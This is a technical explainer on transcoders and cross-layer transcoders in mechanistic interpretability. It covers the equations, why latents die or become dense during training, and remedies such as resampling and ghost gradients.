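# Dead and dense latents in transcoders and cross-layer transcoders: causes, remedies and effects on attribution graphs

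## Transcoders, their latents and the two ways they fail

A transcoder is a neural network that imitates a language model's MLP layer in a form that people can inspect. Transcoders are used in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a model does from its internal computations. Each consists of thousands of simple units called latents, only a few of which are active on any one token (a word or piece of a word). Ideally each latent stands for something recognisable. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) describes one for the small model GPT-2 that responds most strongly to fragments of Polish surnames such as "kowski". Training rarely produces a transcoder in which every latent is like this. Some latents are dead, meaning they never fire, and others are dense, meaning they fire on a large share of all tokens, whatever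 the text is about.

### What a transcoder replaces

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, keeps a running vector for every token, known as the residual stream. Attention layers and MLP layers take turns reading this vector and adding something to it. Attention layers move information between tokens. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on each token separately, and in its classic form it computes

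$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2 .$$

Here $x$ is the layer's input vector, $W_1$ maps it to a larger set of neurons, $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, and $W_2$ maps the neurons' outputs back to the width of the residual stream. Many newer models use gated variants of this formula, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*. The difference hardly matters for what follows, because a transcoder's training uses only the layer's input and output vectors.

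Explaining an MLP layer neuron by neuron works badly because a single neuron tends to respond to many unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the commonly suspected cause, which is that a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), an older kind of dictionary, find readable directions in a model's activations, but they describe the vectors before and after the layer without explaining how the layer turns one into the other. Tracing how a latent before the MLP affects a latent after it may require accounting for an infeasible number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity.

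A transcoder gets around this by standing in for the layer. With $x$ as the MLP's input and $y$ as its output, the transcoder computes

$$a = W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}, \qquad z = \sigma(a), \qquad \hat y = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}},$$

and training minimises

$$\mathcal L = \|y-\hat y\|_2^2 + \lambda\,S(z).$$

The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty $S$ with weight $\lambda$, which some designs leave out. Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the encoder vector of latent $i$. Its dot product with $x$, plus a bias, gives the pre-activation $a_i$, and the activation function $\sigma$ determines whether the latent fires ($z_i > 0$). Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the latent's decoder vector, the direction it adds to the output when it fires.

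Transcoders make the connections between latents simple. On a single token, the direct contribution of latent $i$ to the pre-activation of latent $j$ in a later layer is $i$'s activation $z_i$ times the dot product of $i$'s decoder vector with $j$'s encoder vector. Only $z_i$ depends on the prompt. Attribution graphs, which map the computation behind one prediction as a network of active latents, rely on this linearity.

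Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random transcoder latents and 50 random SAE latents from one layer of Pythia-410M, without knowing which were which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder latents and 38 of the SAE latents. The difference is far too small to rank the two methods, but the result suggests that replacing the layer with a transcoder loses little interpretability.

Ameisen and colleagues call the learned unit a "feature". McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) call it a "latent" in *Gemma Scope 2*, an open collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models, and reserve "feature" for concepts the language model itself may represent. Some of their transcoders have a skip connection, an extra output term $W_{\text{skip}}x$ that captures the linear part of the layer's behaviour without using any latents.

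### Writing to every later layer

Similar latents often turn up in layer after layer when each layer has its own transcoder. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT), the design that Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic used for circuit tracing, lets one latent do the job of several. It reads the residual stream at a single layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The reconstruction of layer $\ell$'s output is therefore a sum over everything that latents up to that layer write:

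$$\hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\, z^{\ell'} .$$

For layer 3, the sum has three terms, one each from the latents of layers 1, 2 and 3. The training loss adds up the reconstruction errors of all layers, so the transcoder's layers must be trained together.

Ameisen and colleagues use no bias terms, while *CLT-Forge*, an open-source training library (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), includes them in both the encoder and decoder. This matters because without a decoder bias, only latents can supply the part of an MLP output that is the same on every token.

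The CLT is only an adequate replacement for the MLP layers. When the largest CLT replaced every MLP in an 18-layer model, the most likely next token matched the original model's on half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tested only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so easy tokens do not inflate this figure.

### Where the autoencoder analogy stops

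An SAE has the same encoder and decoder as a per-layer transcoder and differs only in that it reconstructs its own input instead of predicting $y$ from $x$. Much of what researchers know about dead and dense latents comes from SAEs, and because of this difference, some of it may not apply to transcoders.

In an SAE, each latent reads from and helps reconstruct the same activation vector. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) uses this fact to initialize each encoder vector as a copy of the matching decoder vector, and to subtract a bias vector from the input and add it back to the output. Both techniques are harder to justify in a transcoder, because the MLP's input and output have different averages and a latent may need to detect one direction and write a very different one. Resampling, which restarts a dead latent from an example that the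 dictionary reconstructs badly, has the same problem. In an SAE, that example supplies a direction for both the encoder and decoder vectors, whereas in a transcoder the input can suggest an encoder vector but the decoder vector has to come from the error in the output. These points about transcoders are inferred from the equations, and experiments would have to test how much they matter in practice.

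### Four ways to keep latents quiet

Minimising reconstruction error does not by itself make latents sparse, so the activation function and the penalty have to do so. For example, four latents might have pre-activations of 3.0, 0.9, 0.2 and −1.5 on some token.

**ReLU with an L1 penalty** sets negative values to zero and charges for the total size of what remains:

$$z_i = \max(0, a_i), \qquad S(z)=\sum_i |z_i| .$$

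Three of the four latents fire. Because the penalty grows with the size of an activation, training also pushes the activations of useful latents below the values that would give the best reconstruction, which is called shrinkage.

**JumpReLU** gives every latent its own learned threshold $\theta_i$. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, introduced it to SAEs together with an L0 penalty, which counts active latents and ignores their size:

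$$z_i = a_i\,H(a_i-\theta_i), \qquad S(z)=\sum_i H(a_i-\theta_i),$$

where $H$ is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones. With thresholds of 0.5, the latents at 3.0 and 0.9 fire at full strength and the other two output zero. A count changes in jumps and so has no useful gradient, and training substitutes an approximate one for values close to the threshold. Ameisen and colleagues pair JumpReLU with a smoother penalty,

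$$S(z)=\sum_i \tanh\!\left(c\,\|d_i\|\,z_i\right),$$

in which $d_i$ is all of a latent's decoder vectors joined end to end and $c$ sets how sharply the curve bends. For strongly active latents each term is close to 1, so the sum approximates a count. McDougall and colleagues instead penalise the squared distance between the number of active latents and a target.

**TopK** drops the penalty and fixes the number of active latents directly:

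$$z_i = a_i \ \text{ if } a_i \text{ is among the } K \text{ largest pre-activations of the token, otherwise } 0 .$$

With $K=1$ only the latent at 3.0 survives. Gao and colleagues brought this rule to SAEs for language models.

**BatchTopK**, from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, spends the same budget over a batch of $n$ tokens:

$$z_{i,t} = a_{i,t} \ \text{ if } a_{i,t} \text{ is among the } nK \text{ largest in the batch, otherwise } 0 .$$

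Some tokens then activate a single latent and others more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the rule, because a token processed on its own has no batch to compare against.

### Two numbers for quality

L0 is the average number of active latents per token, so a lower L0 means sparser activations. For a CLT, an L0 figure is ambiguous unless it is specified as per layer or summed over layers. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train CLTs on the 36-layer model Qwen3-8B-Base with a total L0 of 360, or 10 per layer.

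The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) measures how much of the target the dictionary misses. For layer $\ell$,

$$\text{FVU}^{\ell} = \frac{\mathbb E\,\|y^{\ell}-\hat y^{\ell}\|_2^2}{\mathbb E\,\|y^{\ell}-\bar y^{\ell}\|_2^2},$$

where $\bar y^{\ell}$ is the average output of that layer. Zero is perfect, and a dictionary that always predicted the average would score 1. Zhuo and colleagues report the mean over layers, which conceals a good deal. In their CLT with exactly 10 active latents in every layer the mean FVU is 27.64%, but it runs from about 5–12% in the first few layers to over 40% in layers 15 to 19.

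The number of active latents and the error are only meaningful together, because activating more latents lowers the error. Neither measures how evenly the dictionary's latents are used.

### Dead latents and dense latents

That requires knowing each latent's firing frequency, which is the share of tokens on which it is active. The table shows six hypothetical latents over a sample of 10 million tokens.

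| Latent | Tokens on which it fires | Firing frequency | Status |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| A | 9,400,000 | 94% | dense |
| B | 1,700,000 | 17% | dense at a 10% cut-off |
| C | 42,000 | 0.42% | ordinary |
| D | 3,100 | 0.031% | ordinary |
| E | 6 | 0.00006% | barely alive |
| F | 0 | 0% | dead |

A dead latent is one that has not fired on any token in a stated window. Gao and colleagues use a window of 10 million tokens, and Zhuo and colleagues use about 8.2 million. The length of the window matters for latents like E, which would more likely than not count as dead over one million tokens. Barez and colleagues also mention a looser convention, in which a latent may count as dead if it fires on less than 0.01% of tokens. By that convention, E would count as dead but D would not.

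No natural threshold separates dense latents from the rest either, but the SAE literature has mostly settled on calling a latent dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens. Rajamanoharan and colleagues, McDougall and colleagues, and *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) all use this threshold. Few latents exceed it; in an SAE with 131,000 latents, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that fewer than 0.06% did, which is at most about 80.

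The firing frequencies of all latents add up to L0. In the table they sum to about 1.11, and A and B account for more than 99% of that. A dictionary can therefore have a reasonable L0 even when a handful of latents make up a large part of it on every token.

Dead latents waste capacity. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) calculate in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* that a dictionary of 32,000 latents can represent at most 9,600 concepts if 70% of them are dead. Dense latents add nodes to nearly every attribution graph. Even B would fire at least once in about 84% of ten-token prompts if it fired independently on each token.

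Dead and dense latents can have the same cause, even though one looks like too much sparsity and the other like too little. Simon and colleagues found that in SAEs on activations with a large constant component, latents pointing against that component are dead from the start, while those pointing strongly along it start out firing on every input.

### What an idle latent costs in a CLT

A latent in a per-layer transcoder has one encoder vector and one decoder vector. A CLT latent has one encoder vector and a decoder vector for every layer it can write to. The parameter counts below exclude biases and use the dimensions of Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide.

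| Latent | Encoder vectors | Decoder vectors | Parameters |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Per-layer transcoder, any layer | 1 | 1 | 8,192 |
| CLT, reading at layer 1 | 1 | 36 | 151,552 |
| CLT, reading at layer 18 | 1 | 19 | 81,920 |
| CLT, reading at layer 36 | 1 | 1 | 8,192 |

The average CLT latent has 79,872 parameters, nearly ten times as many as a per-layer transcoder latent. A dead CLT latent at layer 1 wastes more than eighteen times as many parameters as a dead per-layer one. Adding layers increases both the number of groups of latents and the average number of decoder vectors per latent, so the total parameter count grows with the square of the depth.

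The CLTs that Zhuo and colleagues compared each have 32,768 latents per layer, or 1.18 million in all, and about 94 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as the model they were trained on. In the JumpReLU version, 41.2% of the latents were dead. If those were spread evenly over the layers, about 39 billion parameters contributed nothing to the reconstruction. The same number of dead latents in per-layer transcoders would have left about 4 billion parameters unused.

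Once activations are sparse enough, Draye and colleagues switch to a decoder routine that looks up only the vectors of latents that fire, so a dead latent adds almost nothing to the decoder's computation. Its parameters still take up memory, and the encoder still has to compute its pre-activation on every token to determine whether it fires.

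## Why a latent stops firing and does not recover

Training improves a latent by following the gradient of the loss, and a latent that outputs zero has no gradient to follow. Take a latent $i$ with encoder vector $w_i$ and decoder vector $d_i$, and write $e = y - \hat y$ for the part of the output that the dictionary currently gets wrong. On a single token, the reconstruction loss gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial d_i} = -2\,z_i\,e, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial w_i} = -2\,(e\cdot d_i)\,\sigma'(a_i)\,x .$$

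Both expressions are zero when the latent is inactive. The decoder gradient vanishes because $z_i = 0$. The encoder gradient vanishes because the activation function is flat wherever its output is zero, so a small change to $w_i$ does not change that output. The latent's encoder bias gets no gradient for the same reason. A latent that is inactive on every token therefore stops learning, even if its decoder vector could have helped.

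Neither formula requires the target to equal the input, so both hold for transcoders as well as SAEs. When a latent in a CLT stops firing, all of its decoder vectors stop learning at once.

Dead latents accumulate because a live latent can die but a dead one cannot easily recover. *Maxwell's Demon at Work* (2024) examines this in ordinary neural networks. Random variation between batches shifts the weights of live units and occasionally causes one to stop firing permanently. Dead units get no gradient, so this variation cannot shift their weights and revive them. Far fewer dead units accumulated in networks trained with artificial Gaussian noise, which also affects dead units.

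JumpReLU leaves a small gap in the trap. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a set of informal research notes, gives the approximate gradient that its training code uses for the threshold $\theta$:

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial \log\theta} \approx -\frac{\theta}{\varepsilon} \quad \text{if } |a-\theta| < \frac{\varepsilon}{2}, \qquad \text{otherwise } 0 .$$

With the suggested bandwidth $\varepsilon = 2$, a latent whose pre-activation comes within 1 of its threshold still gets some gradient. If firing would reduce the error, the threshold falls and the latent may start to fire. A latent whose pre-activation is always more than 1 below its threshold gets no gradient from this term.

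### Always negative, or positive and never selected

A latent can remain inactive for two reasons, which need different remedies. Its pre-activation may be negative on every token, so any activation function based on ReLU outputs zero. Or its pre-activation may be positive on some tokens but never rank among the $K$ largest in a TopK dictionary or exceed its threshold in a JumpReLU one. Simon and colleagues call these outcomes dead-by-ReLU and dead-by-TopK.

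Suppose a TopK dictionary never selects a latent with a pre-activation below 2. A latent whose pre-activations range from 0.2 to 1.4 could fire again without changing, if the pre-activations of the latents above it fell. A latent whose pre-activations range from −9 to −1 would not fire even with no competing latents, so its own pre-activations would have to rise.

Whether a latent in a CLT fires may also depend on its decoder vectors. Zhuo and colleagues multiply each latent's pre-activation by the combined norm of its decoder vectors, then rank the latents of all layers together. A latent in their CLT can therefore fail to fire because its decoder vectors are short, even when its pre-activation is high.

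### Latents that are dead before training starts

Simon and colleagues trace many dead SAE latents to a constant offset in the activations. In their simplest example, one dimension of the activation vector is always near 1,000, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. An encoder weight of +0.01 on the large dimension adds about 10 to a latent's pre-activation on every input, and a weight of −0.01 subtracts about 10. The other dimensions vary too little to change the sign of the pre-activation, so a latent with the positive weight fires on every input and a latent with the negative weight never fires.

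The general version splits the pre-activation into two parts, with $\mu$ as the average activation vector and all biases initially zero:

$$a_i(x) = \underbrace{w_i\cdot\mu}_{\text{constant shift}} + \underbrace{w_i\cdot(x-\mu)}_{\text{varying signal}} .$$

Only the signal depends on the token. If $s$ is the vector of standard deviations of the individual dimensions, the ratio

$$\gamma = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\|s\|}$$

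measures how far the shift outweighs the signal.

From this ratio one can calculate how many latents start out dead. Encoder vectors begin as random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions, so the shifts of different latents follow roughly a normal distribution with standard deviation $\|\mu\|/\sqrt d$. For any one latent, the signal varies between tokens with a standard deviation of about $\|s\|/\sqrt d$. Over $N$ tokens, the largest signal a latent can expect is about $C$ standard deviations, where $C = \Phi^{-1}(1-1/N)$ and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 100,000 tokens $C$ is about 4.26. A latent is dead if its shift is so negative that even this largest signal cannot lift it above zero:

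$$w_i\cdot\mu < -C\,\frac{\|s\|}{\sqrt d}.$$

Dividing by the standard deviation of the shifts cancels $d$ and leaves

$$P(\text{dead by ReLU}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

More data hardly changes the result, since $C$ rises to only 4.75 with a million tokens. As $\gamma$ grows, the share approaches one half, because a random encoder vector is equally likely to point along the mean or against it.

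For TopK the bar is higher than zero. When $\gamma$ is large, the latents with the largest shifts win on nearly every token, so a latent has to reach roughly the level that only $K$ of the $n$ shifts exceed. That level lies $t_K = \Phi^{-1}(1-K/n)$ standard deviations above the average shift, which gives

$$P(\text{dead by TopK}) \approx \Phi\!\left(t_K-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

With $K = 64$ and $n = 8{,}192$, $t_K$ is 2.42. The table works out both formulas for an SAE of this size.

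| $\gamma$ | Never positive | Never among the top 64 | Latents left alive |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.001% | 3.3% | about 7,900 |
| 5 | 19.7% | 94.2% | about 480 |
| 15 | 38.8% | 98.4% | about 130 |

The third column includes the latents in the second, since a latent that is never positive is never in the top 64 either. The TopK figure for $\gamma = 1$ is a rough guide, because the approximation is close only for $\gamma$ above about 3. At $\gamma = 15$, about 130 latents still fire, 64 of them on each token, so on average each fires on about half of all tokens.

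### How far the formulas hold

Simon and colleagues varied $\gamma$ directly in synthetic activations, and the share of dead latents rose steadily with it. They then measured untrained SAEs on 454 combinations of model and layer, from 19 language, image, protein and genome models. The rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the share of dead latents was 0.82 for death by ReLU and 0.89 for death by TopK. So $\gamma$ is a good guide to which layers will have more dead latents, but a rank correlation does not show that the predicted percentages are right.

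In some layers the formula predicts too many dead latents because it assumes that the signal follows a normal distribution, while real activations can have heavier tails. In one layer of the protein model ESM3, the largest signal over 100,000 samples was typically 8 standard deviations, rather than the 4.3 expected from a normal distribution. That is enough to activate latents that the formula counts as dead. Some layers of ESM3 and a related model had 5–15% fewer latents dead by ReLU than predicted.

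A few tokens with very large activations distort $\gamma$ by inflating the standard deviations, which makes the offset look harmless. Simon and colleagues therefore normalise every token to the same size before measuring $\gamma$. Without this step, the correlation within the image model DINOv3-7B was −0.61.

Dead latents are less of a problem in language models than in protein and image models. Before training, TopK left 32.7% of latents dead in one GPT-2 layer, 10.3% in one layer of Pythia-410M and 67.5% in one layer of ModernBERT. Simon and colleagues could still train SAEs with no dead latents on the middle layer of every language model they tried, while even the best settings left most latents dead on many of the protein and image models. But their language models are small and include none of the Gemma, Llama or Qwen models that people commonly train transcoders on. In those models,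 $\gamma$ still has to be measured, which takes a single pass over a batch of activations.

### Why training repairs the offset so slowly

If the bias that an SAE subtracts from its input reached $\mu$, every shift would disappear. The bias moves toward $\mu$ during training, but slowly.

In their synthetic runs at $\gamma = 20$, the two kinds of dead latent recovered at very different speeds. Latents that had been losing the TopK competition revived within about 200,000 steps, even with a frozen bias, because live latents that at first fired strongly to reproduce the mean later reduced their activations and freed places in the top $K$. Latents with negative pre-activations revived only as the bias moved, and with a frozen bias they stayed dead for the whole run.

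The larger the offset, the longer the bias takes to reach the mean. With $\gamma$ at 5 or below, the bias covered about 99% of the distance in 200,000 steps. With $\gamma$ at 20, it had covered about 90% after 2 million steps. At 30 or above, it had covered only 50–70% after 2 million steps, and 75–90% of latents were still dead.

The bias learns the mean slowly for two reasons. First, the gradient of an encoder weight is multiplied by the input, which is large when the mean is large, while the gradient of the bias is not, so live latents learn to reproduce the mean long before the bias does. Second, little error then remains to move the bias further. When Simon and colleagues froze all the weights and trained only the bias, it reached 99% of the mean in about 120,000 steps, whereas in normal training it had reached about 87% after a million.

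Recovery also kills some latents. As the live latents reduce their activations, some fall below zero, and then only the bias can revive them. At $\gamma = 20$ these new deaths offset half of the TopK revivals, and at 30 or above they offset nearly all of them. The total number of dead latents can then appear stable while many individual latents die or revive. AuxK prevents many of these deaths at moderate $\gamma$ but few at high $\gamma$.

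Two layers with the same $\gamma$ can still recover at different rates, because the bias has to move the full length of the mean $\mu$. A layer of AlphaFold3 and a layer of ESM3 both have a $\gamma$ of about 15, and both started with about 98% of latents dead, as the formula predicts. But $\mu$ is about 160 times longer in the AlphaFold3 layer. After the same amount of training, 98% of that layer's latents were still dead, compared with 83% in the ESM3 layer.

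Ameisen and colleagues trained the largest CLT for their 18-layer model on about 3 billion tokens. With batches of 32,768 tokens, the size Anthropic recommends for its dictionaries, that would be about 92,000 steps. Step counts from a small synthetic SAE do not translate directly to a CLT, but a repair that needs hundreds of thousands of steps is unlikely to finish in a run of this length.

### Activations that vary in only a few directions

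Subtracting the mean from the activations before training removes the offset, and for most models this was enough to prevent death at initialisation. The clearest exception was the genome model Evo1. In the layer that Simon and colleagues tested, even with centring, 73% of latents were dead at initialisation and about 58% were dead after training. Four of the 4,096 directions in that layer account for 99% of the variance. Latents aligned with those directions have much larger pre-activations than the rest, so TopK repeatedly selects them over the others.

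To test this explanation, Simon and colleagues gradually evened out the variance between directions. The share of dead latents fell steadily from 73% and reached zero well before the variances were fully equal. The early layers of several other protein and image models showed a weaker form of the problem, with 20–26% of latents dead after centring. None of the language models had dead latents after centring.

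*Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) reports a related pattern in Llama-3.1-8B. It compares effective rank, an estimate of how many directions the activations use, with the number of dead latents in published SAEs. Attention outputs used about 60% of the available directions, and SAEs trained on them had many dead latents. MLP outputs and the residual stream used about 90%, and their SAEs had few dead latents, except for those on MLP outputs in the last two layers. These percentages are not comparable with those of Simon and colleagues, who compute effective rank from variances instead of standard deviations and so get lower values for the same data.

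Judging from where the variance lies, this cause should matter less for transcoders, which read the residual stream or a normalised copy of it, than for SAEs on attention outputs. But Wang and colleagues also report that initialising latents in the directions the data uses reduced the number of dead ones in transcoder-like replacement models, which suggests that the problem occurs there to some extent.

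### Latents that die during training

Most latents in a dictionary can die during training even if all of them were alive at the start. Gao and colleagues found up to 90% dead latents in SAEs on language models without their two countermeasures, and the proportion grew with the size of the dictionary. Simon and colleagues did not have this problem with language models, but their SAEs had 8,192 latents, while Gao and colleagues' largest had 16 million. The offset alone therefore doesn't reliably predict how many latents will die in a very wide dictionary.

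One reason is that latents that rarely fire get little training signal. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for convergence on GPT-2 grows only as about $n^{0.6}$, where $n$ is the number of latents. If the number of active latents per token is fixed, each doubling of $n$ then leaves the average latent with about 24% fewer tokens on which it gets a gradient. They note that this decline cannot continue indefinitely, because the number of tokens per latent would approach zero.

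**A high learning rate** can kill a latent in one step. If an update overshoots and leaves the pre-activation negative on every token, no later gradient corrects it. Gao and colleagues measured convergence rather than deaths, and found that the largest learning rate at which training converges falls as $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of latents, so a dictionary with 16 times as many latents needs a rate four times lower.

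Overshooting remains a plausible mechanism, but direct evidence from an SAE experiment supports it only weakly. Simon and colleagues write that the learning rate alone can raise the share of dead latents from near zero to over 90% on synthetic data, with or without centring. But the results they cite show fewer than 6% dead in centred SAEs across a hundredfold range of learning rates. The uncentred SAEs had over 84% dead at every rate except the highest, which is the opposite of what overshooting would produce.

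Adam, the usual optimizer, can make the problem worse. It divides a running average of recent gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. Both averages shrink towards zero while a latent is silent, so when the latent finally fires again, the denominator is far too small for the new gradient. With Adam's common decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999, the first update after a very long silence is about 3.2 times the learning rate for each weight. The running average of gradients keeps moving the weights over the following steps, to a total of about 32 times the learning rate, even if the latent never fires again. (These figures ignore the small constant that Adam adds to the denominator.) If that gradient pointed towards less activity, the updates may leave the latent unable to fire again.

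*Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner* (2023) describes this effect, which it calls "stale momentum", in ordinary networks trained on images. Neurons kept dying under Adam and RMSProp. RMSProp, which has the shrinking denominator but no momentum in its basic form, did not move neurons after they died. Plain gradient descent with momentum did keep moving them, but it did less damage overall, which suggests that the denominator is the main cause. *Dynamics of Stochastic Momentum with Sparse Updates in High Dimensions* (2026) analyses the role of momentum theoretically, in the case where parameters that rarely receive gradients drift along outdated ones between updates. Neither result comes from a transcoder, but Anthropic's recipe for SAEs and related dictionaries uses Adam with these same settings.

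**Sparsity pressure** kills latents that have not yet become useful. For a latent that is currently firing, the gradient of the full loss with respect to its activation is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial z_i} = -2\,e\cdot d_i + \lambda\,S'(z_i).$$

Training strengthens the latent's activation only if its decoder vector $d_i$ reduces the error by enough to outweigh the penalty. Early in training, $d_i$ points in a roughly random direction, so it is as likely to increase the error as to reduce it, while the penalty always pushes the activation down. If the penalty coefficient $\lambda$ reaches its full value before $d_i$ points in a useful direction, the activation may shrink on every token where the latent fires until it no longer fires on any.

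Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) attributes a large group of almost silent latents in its early SAEs to encoder weights that in effect acted as a second negative bias. The latents' encoder vectors were nearly identical, while their decoder vectors looked random. The encoder vectors put nearly all their weight on model neurons that were weakly active across the whole dataset. Because the SAE subtracted a bias from its input, these neurons supplied a nearly constant value, and the encoder could lower its pre-activations everywhere by giving them weights of the opposite sign.

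To separate this cause from the offset, Simon and colleagues trained a centred ReLU SAE on an image model. No latents were dead at the start, but with the strongest L1 penalty they tried, about 80% died during training.

The evidence is more direct for CLTs. Zhuo and colleagues report that many latents die in their JumpReLU CLT if the number of active latents falls too quickly, so they had to tune the penalty over repeated runs to make it fall gradually. Even the tuned run ended with 41.2% dead latents, compared with 3.0–3.2% in their TopK versions. The activation function alone may not explain this gap, which was measured on one model, because the JumpReLU run also used a pre-activation penalty and the TopK runs used an auxiliary loss based on AuxK.

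In a joint replication by several organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues trained per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2. They found that the strength of the sparsity penalty, the constant inside its tanh function and the learning rate interact, and that a bad combination can leave many latents dead. TopK needed less tuning but also produced many dead latents without a countermeasure. TopK alone therefore does not guarantee a death rate as low as that of Zhuo and colleagues.

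A slow ramp in the sparsity penalty is not strictly necessary to keep most latents alive. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on synthetic data, trains JumpReLU SAEs with the penalty applied from the first step, while an automatic tuner adjusts its strength to reach a target L0, and few latents die. These settings were chosen to suit synthetic data, so they may not work elsewhere.

Learned thresholds also carry a risk of training collapse. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies one such collapse in an SAE on the residual stream of SmolLM3-3B. The thresholds were fixed for the first 80,000 steps, and the collapse began a median of 8 steps after they were allowed to change. It spread through dead latents and was suppressed by resetting the thresholds of latents that the training procedure had restarted. The collapse did not occur at the other model locations tested in the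 paper.

### What changes in a transcoder

Simon and colleagues say only that centring may help transcoders, and they did not train any. But their formula for death by ReLU uses only the encoder vectors and the inputs, so it should apply to any transcoder whose encoder vectors start in random directions and whose biases start at zero. Recovery should work differently in transcoders.

An SAE uses the same parameter for its input and output biases (*Sparse but Wrong*, 2025), so output errors can still change a dead latent's pre-activation by moving this shared bias. A transcoder's output bias learns the average MLP output and does not affect any pre-activation. Adding a separate input bias would not solve the problem, because it would receive gradient only through live latents and nothing in the loss would pull it towards the average input.

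By this reasoning, a transcoder latent whose pre-activation is negative on every token cannot revive through ordinary training, because nothing except leftover momentum would change its pre-activation on a given token. The closest measured case is the SAE with a frozen bias, in which such latents stayed dead throughout. For transcoders this is an inference, and it assumes plain ReLU with no extra loss for inactive latents.

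Some CLTs, like that of Ameisen and colleagues, have no encoder bias. Zhuo and colleagues omit all biases, and *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026), which applies CLTs to image models, also omits the encoder bias. The recipe in Anthropic's 2025 notes includes encoder biases and initializes them so that every latent fires at a chosen rate, which cancels the shift before training begins. A CLT without encoder biases cannot cancel the shift this way. Even so, the TopK CLTs that Zhuo and colleagues trained on Qwen3-8B-Base ended with only about 3% of latents dead, so the lack of biases was not a major obstacle there once an auxiliary loss was in place.

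The CLT penalty also acts differently on individual latents. In the version that Ameisen and colleagues use, the gradient for a latent at layer $\ell$ becomes

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial z_i} = -2\sum_{\ell'\ge \ell} e^{\ell'}\!\cdot d_i^{\ell'} + \lambda\,c\,\|d_i\|\,\text{sech}^2\!\left(c\,\|d_i\|\,z_i\right),$$

where $d_i^{\ell'}$ is the decoder vector for layer $\ell'$ and $\|d_i\|$ is the norm of all of them joined together. A latent with 36 decoder vectors of length 0.1 has a joined norm of 0.6, six times that of a per-layer latent with one such vector. With Anthropic's setting of $c = 4$, the penalty pushes the CLT latent down almost six times as hard when both have an activation of 0.1. At an activation of 1.0 the order reverses, and the push on the CLT latent is less than a quarter as strong, because its penalty has almost levelled off.

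So the penalty pushes strongly on a CLT latent that writes to many layers while its activations are weak, but only slightly once they are strong. If the latent helps at all 36 layers, the combined benefit can easily outweigh the penalty. A latent that helps at only one layer gains no more than a per-layer latent would, yet its unused decoder vectors still add to its penalty until training shrinks them. This follows from the equation and would apply mainly to latents with low thresholds, since JumpReLU outputs zero for inputs below the threshold. It suggests that a penalty that rises too quickly would do the most damage in the early layers of a CLT, whose latents have the most decoder vectors.

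## Neuron resampling and ghost gradients

The earliest widely used remedies for dead latents were resampling, which overwrites a dead latent's weights, and ghost gradients, an extra loss that provides a gradient to latents the normal loss cannot train. Anthropic introduced them for SAEs in October 2023 and January 2024 respectively, and had stopped using both by April 2024. Groups that train CLTs now have other tools, such as AuxK and pre-activation penalties. The older methods are still worth understanding, partly because AuxK is in effect the successor to ghost gradients and because their history shows that a method can revive latents without improving the dictionary.

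### Restarting a dead latent

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on the MLP activations of a one-layer transformer. Training took a million steps with 8,192 activation vectors in each. Their resampling procedure works as follows:

1. After 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 steps, find every latent that has not fired in the previous 12,500 steps.
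2. Compute the SAE's loss on 819,200 randomly chosen inputs.
3. Give each input a probability proportional to the square of its loss.
4. For each dead latent, draw one input with these probabilities, scale it to length 1 and use it as the new decoder vector.
5. Scale the same input to 0.2 times the average length of the live latents' encoder vectors and use it as the new encoder vector. Set the encoder bias to zero.
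6. Reset the values that the Adam optimizer stores for every weight and bias that changed.

If $x_s$ is the sampled input and $\bar n$ the average encoder length among live latents, the new latent has

$$d_i = \frac{x_s}{\|x_s\|}, \qquad w_i = 0.2\,\bar n\,\frac{x_s}{\|x_s\|}, \qquad b_i = 0 .$$

Squaring the loss concentrates sampling on the inputs with the highest loss, so an input with three times the loss of another is nine times as likely to be selected. The factor of 0.2 makes the new latent respond a fifth as strongly as a live latent with the same encoder direction and average encoder norm, which limits how much it disturbs the rest of the dictionary. The bias also has to change, because a strongly negative bias left over from the old latent could keep the new one inactive.

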